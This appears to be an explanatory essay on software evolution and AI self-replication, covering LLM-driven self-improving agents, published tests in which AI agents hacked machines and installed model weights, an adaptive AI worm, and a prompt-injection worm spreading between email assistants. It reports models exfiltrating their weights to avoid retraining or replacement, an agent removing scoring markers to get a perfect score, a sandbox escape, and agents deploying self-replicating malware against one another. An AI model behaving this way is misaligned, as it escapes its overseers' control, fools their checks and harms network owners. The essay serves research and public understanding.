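A program can accumulate far more random changes and still work if broken versions are discarded along the way. If each change leaves a program working 36.8% of the time, only about one program in 22,000 would still work after ten changes. But Schulte and colleagues tested a small sorting program after every change and continued only from versions that worked. This produced working versions 250 changes away from the original.

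Most of these changes were neutral, so they gave the program no new ability. The result closest to an improvement came from a separate experiment. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 working variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to pass that test.

Computers on a real network also copy a worm too accurately for it to vary much, whereas Ray deliberately set Tierra's error rate high enough for evolution.

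### Accidental mutants among real viruses

Ray wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms were "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". The macro viruses that spread a few years later are the best evidence against him. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and a macro virus copies its macros from one document to another.

*Macro Virus Identification Problems*, by the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, explains that macro viruses often consist of several independent macros, so one virus can be a subset of another. If a virus loses a macro while copying itself, the result may be a new virus. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints a 1999 article, calls such viruses "devolved". Only some can still spread. The Rapi family was famous for its several devolved variants.

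*Mushy Mutating Macros* argues that macro viruses survive copying errors much better than viruses in machine code, which are mostly brittle. Programs in macro languages contain a lot of text they can run without. Damage to a programmer's comment, for instance, changes the virus without stopping it.

Viruses also combined by accident. Two macro viruses could infect the same document, one running when a user opened it and the other when the user closed it. The behaviour of such a mixture depended on which virus's copying function ran (Virus Bulletin, 1999). Similarly, a virus such as Sality, which attaches to program files, can infect a worm's file, and the worm can then carry the virus to new machines.

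In one case, Microsoft's software created a mutant virus. Word 97 automatically translated macros from older documents into a new macro language, and it was supposed to block viruses. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, the blocking didn't work in a test version. Somebody opened and saved a document containing the Wazzu.A virus, Word translated it, and the translated virus spread around the world from that one document.

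This left antivirus companies with a dilemma, which Bontchev discusses in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*. To recognise translated viruses in advance, they would have had to translate the old viruses in their own collections and so create new ones, which they considered unethical.

Ray's statement is therefore too strong. Macro viruses passed on accidental changes, and some changed versions spread while others died out, which meets the basic conditions for evolution. But the known changes were mostly losses of code, plus a translation that Microsoft's programmers had designed. None of these accounts describes a virus that became steadily better at spreading through accumulated accidents, as Tierra's programs did. Many viruses scramble their own code in every copy to avoid detection, but programmers wrote the scrambling routine, and it changes how the code looks without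 changing what the virus does.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random mutation does not favor useful changes over useless ones, but language models can propose changes that make sense. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) argued that a model trained on code, including records of how programmers had revised it, could imitate the changes a person would make. They used such a model to evolve hundreds of thousands of working programs that designed simulated walking robots, a task absent from the model's original training data.

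Edits written by a language model break programs less often than random edits do. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), the two better prompts produced 292 and 230 edits that passed all of a program's tests, while two standard kinds of random edit produced 166 and 91. But the model's edits were less varied, and the random methods produced over 50% more distinct edits.

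This lack of variety can be severe. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details, such as "left" for "right", within the same few structures. Ordinary random mutation did not get stuck like this.

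The result resembles the attractors that Claidière and colleagues describe in human culture. But Gurkan and colleagues deliberately left out selection, which could keep an unusual program in use long enough for the model to build on it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) added selection. It used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a virtual machine. Each new program had to compete against all the earlier winners, and later programs became harder to beat in general. Core War programs were another of Ray's examples of software that copies itself but doesn't evolve. They do evolve when a language model supplies the changes and an outside program runs the tournament. Separate runs tended to arrive at similar behaviour.

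### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same method can improve AI agents. Around 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a "scaffold". The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, including the model's instructions and its tools for reading and editing files. The model never changes, so only the scaffold evolves.

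Each round has four steps:

1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent's test records go to a language model, which proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The control program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

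After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included a tool for viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and a procedure for trying a problem several times and choosing the best answer.

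The gains carried over to another model and another set of tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first scaffold's score.

Keeping an archive also helped. The final agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that always built on the latest version made less progress. Progress levelled off early when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents.

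The researchers chose the tasks and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, and the agents could change neither. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits. This process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, since an agent leaves more descendants only by doing well at something people want.

Even so, badly designed tests were again a problem. In a side experiment, the team tried to evolve agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. The scoring program relied on special markers in the agents' records to detect these claims. One agent received a perfect score after removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

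### The 2026 successors

Later systems changed how the loop chooses parents and what information it uses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may still be a good starting point (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can compare its failures across several tasks or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. This system raised the Polyglot score of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with a different model.

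Most of the rise from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7% to the newer system's 93.3% does not come from better evolution, because the newer system started with a much stronger model. Before any evolution, that model already scored higher than the older system did at the end. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) similarly lists results for several of these systems that come from different models and sets of tasks.

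In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wrote the fixed routine that turned test results into a proposal for the next change. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite this routine too. They improved at designing rewards for simulated robots and at predicting which research papers a conference would accept. Their score on the second task rose from 0 to 0.71, but the zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

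Some of what the hyperagents learned about improving agents, such as keeping a record of past results, also helped with the new task of grading answers to difficult mathematics problems. In the main experiments, however, people still set the tests and the rules for choosing parents. The researchers say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further and removed task scores from the loop. In each generation of their system, ELITE, an agent produces several modified versions of itself. A language model reads all their code, selects changes that should work well together and builds one successor. The agent's score on 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%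 on the same tasks, which puts ELITE less than two tasks behind the better one.

ELITE needed no task scores to guide it, but its performance collapsed without automatic checks that each new version would run. In terms of the Price equation, almost all of the improvement comes from changes made during copying rather than from some versions leaving more copies than others. This is more like an engineer revising a design than like natural selection. The direction of change therefore depends on the model's judgement and the researchers' instructions to it, rather than on a benchmark.

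In all of these systems, the researchers also provide everything that a worm has to obtain for itself. Their control program stores the agents' code, starts each new version on a computer and gives it access to a language model. The agents never have to find another machine or start running on it, and they stop reproducing if the researchers stop the control program.

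## Can AI systems copy themselves onto other machines?

In tests published since May 2026, AI systems have broken into machines and installed working copies of open-weight models there, and some of the copies then did the same to other machines. But the researchers had put a weakness in every target and left it undefended. The tests are good evidence of what AI systems can do when a target is easy, but they provide little evidence of how common such targets are.

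### What a working copy requires

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was used in the May tests. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

An AI system needs access to its weights before it can copy them. A closed model such as Claude or GPT would have to steal its weights from its company's servers. For an open-weight model, getting access takes almost no effort.

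The copy also needs a suitable machine, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs). Renting one is fairly cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $1–2 an hour for a machine that can run the smaller models tested, and $5–8 for one that can run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. But renting takes money and an account with a cloud company. The alternative is to break into someone else's machine.

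Finally, for the copy to work, the new machine needs software that can load the weights and answer requests. It also needs a scaffold, without which the copy can write text but can't act on other computers.

### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line" by copying itself. They used two open-weight models, Llama3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which were weaker than the best models of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work, reports that the models created running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The commentary notes gaps in the statistics and answers "yes and no" to whether the result is worrying.

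In March 2025, the same team reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it had tested could copy themselves. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials, but Air and colleagues point out that the researchers had given it direct access to the target. The models already had their own weights and a place to put them, so the Fudan tests covered only installation. Installation might take a technician an afternoon, but people have documented it thoroughly in the text that models learn from.

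The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested more of the steps. In RepliBench, published in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The models were weakest at passing the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers and at setting up copies that would last.

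The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The tasks were also separate, whereas a real attempt has to complete every step in sequence. A model that completes each of four steps half the time will complete all four about 6% of the time.

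Scores on the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. But nobody had yet shown an AI system breaking into a machine and copying itself there in a single run.

### Breaking in and moving in

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did this in May 2026. In most of their tests, an agent ran on one simulated machine and could reach a second, which hosted a small website with one deliberate security flaw, a common and fairly simple one. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find the login details for the machine behind the website, and set up a working copy of the model and its scaffold there. The agent got no human help after that. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

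The results for the first target were:

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
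| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for breaking into a machine and installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B there. Claude did not copy itself, since its weights never left Anthropic's servers. The highest rate for a model copying its own weights is 33%, for Qwen3.6-27B. The Claude result matters mostly as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable as Claude.

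The rates also leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused so often that only 7% of all its runs produced a copy. When refusals are counted, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15%, and that of Qwen3.6-27B, which refused less, falls to 27%. Refusals are a weak defence for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. Refusals were also inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task.

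Nearly all the models could break in, but the older ones tended to fail at the installation. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight, and only two of those copies worked. Opus 4.5 also got in every time it tried and ended with six working copies. The jump to 81% nine months after Opus 4 therefore came from better system administration, not better hacking. Many of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's runs failed when the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying.

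On real networks, finding a suitable server and breaking into it would probably be harder than in the tests. Air and colleagues say that their targets lacked the firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection that real websites tend to have, and that real websites rarely store the login details for the machine they run on. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that an open-weight model can reach and break into. Such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet. Futurism reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly also raised doubts about the test conditions.

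These objections apply most strongly to the hacking, where other evidence shows the fastest progress. Air and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited real vulnerabilities by itself and escaped from an isolated test environment, but did not copy its weights. No experiment has combined hacking of that quality with copying, but it is hard to see why a model good at both would fail to combine them.

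### Chains of copies

A replicator's copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested this by saving each machine that an agent had taken over and starting the next attack from it, against a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Because each step had a different target, the decline doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation. The copies broke in at least as often as the original, but most of their runs failed during installation.

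In these tests, the researchers' software restarted the agent at each step. In a stricter version, the agent itself had to launch its successor's attack after checking that the copy worked. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did this in two of 32 runs.

One demonstration used four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt that contained no attack code. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights and scaffold there, passed on the prompt and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian machine, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

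That is about 54 minutes per copy, almost the same as the early pace of the Code Red worm. But the AI system had only three vulnerable machines to find, compared with hundreds of thousands for Code Red, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next machine under a name given in the prompt. The demonstration also depended on some luck. If every step had the 33% success rate that the same model achieved against the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. However, an attacker or an agent could try again after a failure.

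Air and colleagues argue that defenders would struggle to keep up, because each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Sending 119 gigabytes to a machine that has never received anything like it should be easier to notice than most intrusions, but Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. This is a good answer, since most of the suitable GPUs are in those places.

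Without anyone suggesting it, some agents worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from the first machine. This avoids a long transfer from the attacking machine, but Hugging Face's operators and the target's owner can look for the download.

### A worm on a company network

An AI-driven worm doesn't need a GPU on every machine it infects if the infected machines can share access to a language model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm and tested it in June on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. The worm installed an open-weight language model on machines with a suitable GPU. On the rest, it installed only the agent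 software, which sent queries to a model running elsewhere.

The researchers ran the test 15 times, for seven days each, starting with one agent that had no information about the network's layout or vulnerabilities. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent in any run was seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be the worm's success rate on the vulnerabilities it identified.

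Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there in 88% of cases on average. This is far better than the Qwen models did in May, but the comparison is slightly unfair because many of the June copies were much easier to make. Machines without a GPU received only the agent software, not the weights. Strictly speaking, those copies are not AI self-replication, so some of the 20.4 machines do not count. They were still useful to the worm, since each gave it a new position from which to attack.

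The worm also had borrowed computing power before it infected anything. At the start of each run, its language model ran on GPUs outside the company network, which the researchers treated as machines the worm had captured earlier. The model moved onto the company's own GPUs as the worm took them over. So the runs show a worm sustaining itself once it has some computing power, but they don't cover the stage at which it has none.

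The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for such attacks. Such models lose track of what they have already tried, write faulty code and lack knowledge of specialised techniques. Guan and colleagues built elaborate software around the model that supplied the missing knowledge and stopped it from repeating failed attempts. They have withheld much of the design, so a competent attacker would have to reinvent it. The worm's abilities therefore owe a great deal to its programmers, as has been true of every successful worm so far.

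The model made the June worm more flexible. The worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it, so a patch would close only one route and the worm could look for another. The test included three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, and in some cases the worm exploited such flaws by reading the published warnings about them. This could leave defenders much less time than the two months they had before WannaCry.

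Guan and colleagues emphasise that stolen computing makes each new infection free for the attacker. This was already true of the Slammer and Code Red worms. The change is that tailoring an attack to a particular machine no longer requires an expert's time, which used to limit such attacks to valuable targets.

The worm spread slowly compared with older ones. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 38 hours on average, while Code Red doubled in 37 minutes. Part of the slowness must come from the size of the network, because a worm that has taken most of the easy machines spends its time failing on difficult ones. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies kept retrying the machines that had resisted and nobody tried to stop it during the week.

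That last condition is a big concession, because every machine on the network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit and none ran software to detect or block intruders. Guan and colleagues call the density of flaws artificial. They say they were testing whether the agent could reason about realistic flaws and adapt to them, not whether it could find rare targets or hide. They also left out anything that would help the worm avoid detection, so a malicious version could be stealthier than theirs. The obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with ordinary defences switched on, and the result is hard to predict from this one.

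Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, though nobody had told it to improve itself. Such changes would matter for evolution only if later copies inherited them. The researchers had thought an agent might tamper with any safeguard it could reach, so they enforced its network limits from outside the virtual machines.

### Anthropic's TV boxes

Both of those tests assume that some infected machines have powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October 2026 report for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI system could spread through cheap household devices instead. They concluded that small models may be "months away" from being able to do so.

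They looked at several parts of the problem separately, including whether they could run the model at all. They split Google's open-weight model Gemma4-26B across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, and got it to work, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. It produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that speed, a 1,000-token plan takes 43 minutes to write, and a whole day yields about 34,000 tokens.

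To copy itself, an AI system also has to cope with unfamiliar hardware. A worm's author normally has to prepare it for every type of device it will infect. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine hardware types. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in order.

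The researchers tested the whole sequence on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model, was the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. But each imitation device had an open port that required no login, so almost no hacking was needed. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server.

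Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments contained no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and saw the report as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

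Kurtzer is mostly right about this experiment. The model never ran on the machines it reached, so it did not replicate itself there, and the devices required no password, so reaching them did not test its hacking ability. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both limits and said the open port made their result an upper bound on real-world success. But Kurtzer's objection doesn't apply to the May tests, in which the agents had to break into machines, the copies ran on those machines, and the copies then captured others. It remains unproven that this can happen on devices as weak as a TV box.

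Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, which they call a rough estimate. Matching GLM-5.2 means passing the same simplified test. A small model that passed would still have to get past a password and run at the speed a TV box allows.

Even a successful worm of this kind would have little computing power. Kimwolf was a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Stanciuc reports the researchers' estimate that a network of this size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anyone can rent that many chips for $100–160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, which is much more direct than hijacking two million devices.

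An attacker might still prefer TV boxes in people's homes to cloud servers, because a cloud company can close an account but nobody can switch off two million TV boxes at once. The researchers worry most about this lack of a central point to shut down. But each copy would take a day or more, so people would have far more time to react than they did with Slammer. The worm would also have to send very large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and internet providers could notice this traffic and cut off the infected customers.

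### Do AI systems copy themselves unprompted?

People set the goal in all the successful tests from May to October. An attacker could do the same, so the results are relevant to deliberate misuse even if the models only follow instructions. They provide very little evidence about whether an AI system would start spreading without being asked. Air and colleagues make the same distinction and say they measured only ability.

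A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models are inclined to copy themselves. It gave them access to Kubernetes, a system for running copies of programs across many machines, and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate themselves. But Kubernetes is designed to start copies of programs, so doing this requires no break-in, and a model that starts too many under pressure may only be overdoing its job.

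A threat to the model itself can have a similar effect. Air and colleagues cite tests in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that a successor would replace them. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then sent its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The behaviour is real, but researchers had to construct the situation carefully to produce it. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models' ability rose.

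In August 2026, Anthropic described a case of replication that nobody had assigned. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite a shared piece of software in a different programming language, so no two could both succeed. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

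Claude can release a self-copying program while its own weights stay where they are, so this result is closer to earlier computer worms than to a model escaping. It is still more troubling than the results of tests with staged threats, because conflicting instructions are common in any large organisation. An agent competing for shared machines could naturally use a self-copying program to win, even if it had no desire to survive.

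The best-known break-in by AI agents outside a laboratory happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that an autonomous agent system ran the intrusion from start to finish and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack shows that agents can break into more than the websites that researchers have weakened for laboratory tests. But to replicate, agents must also copy their weights to another machine. Agents already running on a company's hardware have no practical need to move them, because they can attack others from there.

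### Text that AI agents pass on

A piece of text that AI systems repeat can spread much more easily than a system that has to copy itself. Suppose that an AI assistant reads Alice's email and writes her replies. A message arrives with a passage that the assistant mistakes for an instruction to include that same passage in outgoing messages. The assistant includes it in a reply to Bob, whose own assistant makes the same mistake. The passage can spread this way without Alice or Bob reading it.

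Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm of this kind in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, the text spread between applications that look up stored documents before a language model writes an answer. The text stays in circulation because an assistant can retrieve an infected stored message again long after it arrived.

This is the closest fit in these experiments to the original claim that data could become a replicator. The text is passive data, like a chain letter, and its wording determines whether it gets copied. Chain letters and the chatbot "seeds" that people repost on Reddit need a gullible or sentimental reader, but here a machine reads the text, follows the instruction and sends the copy. The text can also be much smaller than a model's weights, and it needs no GPU of its own because it uses computing that Alice and Bob already pay for.

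The text's spread depends heavily on assistants making one kind of mistake. If an assistant's developer trains its model to ignore such passages, the text stops spreading among all of that company's customers at once, much as npm can delete an infected package for everybody. An assistant may also reword the text as it passes it on. Most changes would presumably ruin the text, and an occasional one might help it spread, but researchers wrote the known example specifically to spread.

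The same idea changes how to interpret the May experiment. When Qwen3.6-27B moved from Canada to India, each agent passed its successor the weights, the scaffold and the original prompt. The prompt instructed the next copy to break into another machine. Without it, the weights would have sat unused on the disk, like the DNA in John Wilkins's example of a test tube. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the parent machine. Any change that training had made to the parent's weights would have been lost in those runs, but a change to the prompt could have been passed on.

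## Would selection make AI systems dangerous?

If AI systems begin to pass on altered prompts or code, selection will favour the alterations that lead to more copies. The argument's fourth premise is that these need not be the alterations people want. Since 2023, an AI safety researcher, two philosophers, two biologists and a computer scientist have disputed this premise. They all think AI systems evolving without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is and whether competition between companies already pushes AI in the same direction.

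### Why competition might favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may come to dominate AI development. He argues that AI will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because companies will run many different AI agents and build new ones by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers will adopt some more widely than others.

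Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its egg in another bird's nest. Hendrycks gives the example of two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one built into its owner's daily operations. When the owner cuts costs, it removes the one that is easy to switch off. Such systems gradually disappear, leaving the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody wants that outcome.

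He also imagines one company telling its agent "don't break the law" and another telling its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the options of the first, plus a few illegal ones. If those are profitable, rivals will copy the second agent. A careful developer who builds a law-abiding agent may therefore have little effect on which agents most companies end up using.

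Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, is much stronger and much harder to understand. Language models are even harder to understand, and users keep discovering abilities that the developers did not know about. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that competition makes AI systems more selfish, since AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue.

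Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly in his paper. He applies it to an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the system has no concept of a person. By that standard, a power loom would also be selfish. Competition very probably does favour AI that is selfish in this broad sense, but the catastrophic conclusion depends on a narrower claim, that competition favours systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

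### Breeding AI like dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that one can infer very little from these conditions about what will evolve.

The "new replicators" argument uses a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Populations differ in how accurately their members are copied, whether small changes tend to have small effects, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Bacteria in a flask are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without variation.

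Boudry and Friederich also consider AI development a marginal case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge, and engineers often redesign a system in one large step instead of many small ones. Most importantly, the people who choose which systems to keep have some foresight.

Dog breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce.

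Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. AI models are fully domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that breeders in a competitive market have less choice than they seem to, because they must select whatever keeps them in business. A family can choose a gentle dog without losing anything, but a company that turns down a ruthless AI sales agent may lose customers to a competitor that uses one.

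Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made air travel safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can be ruined. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They add that nuclear power became safer too, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

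This is a good answer to the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but a weaker one to Hendrycks's example of the law-breaking agent. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, whereas the owner of a dishonest sales agent profits while other people bear the harm. Boudry and Friederich say that competition improves safety only if customers, regulators or courts reward safety. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure.

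Even so, they don't think people need to understand how a system works to guide its selection. Breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Sometimes the results were bad, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. But the poison was an accident, and the potatoes would become more poisonous with each generation only if the poison made people more likely to plant them.

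### When the breeder judges by appearances

Human selection can spread a trait that nobody wants if the trait makes a system look better than it is. Hendrycks observes that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they believe is true. This favours systems that tell users what they want to hear.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites the same flattery as a sign of successful domestication. He describes current AI systems as obedient, helpful and sometimes annoyingly sycophantic because companies, regulators and customers all push them that way. Both interpretations are fair, because people did select for flattery, but many of them would have preferred honesty. Still, flattering users to please them is far from seeking power over them.

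Deception is a harder case, because a system that understood how people were judging it could hide its selfish traits until it was safe to reveal them. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. For the explanation to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

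Charles Ofria's digital organisms did something close to this when they evolved to evade his test for fast copying. But those programs copied themselves, so a fast copier that escaped detection automatically left more descendants. When a company does the copying, being hidden does not help a trait spread unless it also makes the model more attractive to the company or its customers.

### Breeders and ecosystems

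In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a new version of the argument by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels; and Eörs Szathmáry, who helped to develop the theory of major transitions in evolution. They accept much of what Boudry and Friederich say about domestication.

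They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the goals and control which systems reproduce, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, as in Tierra, and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs, so evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence.

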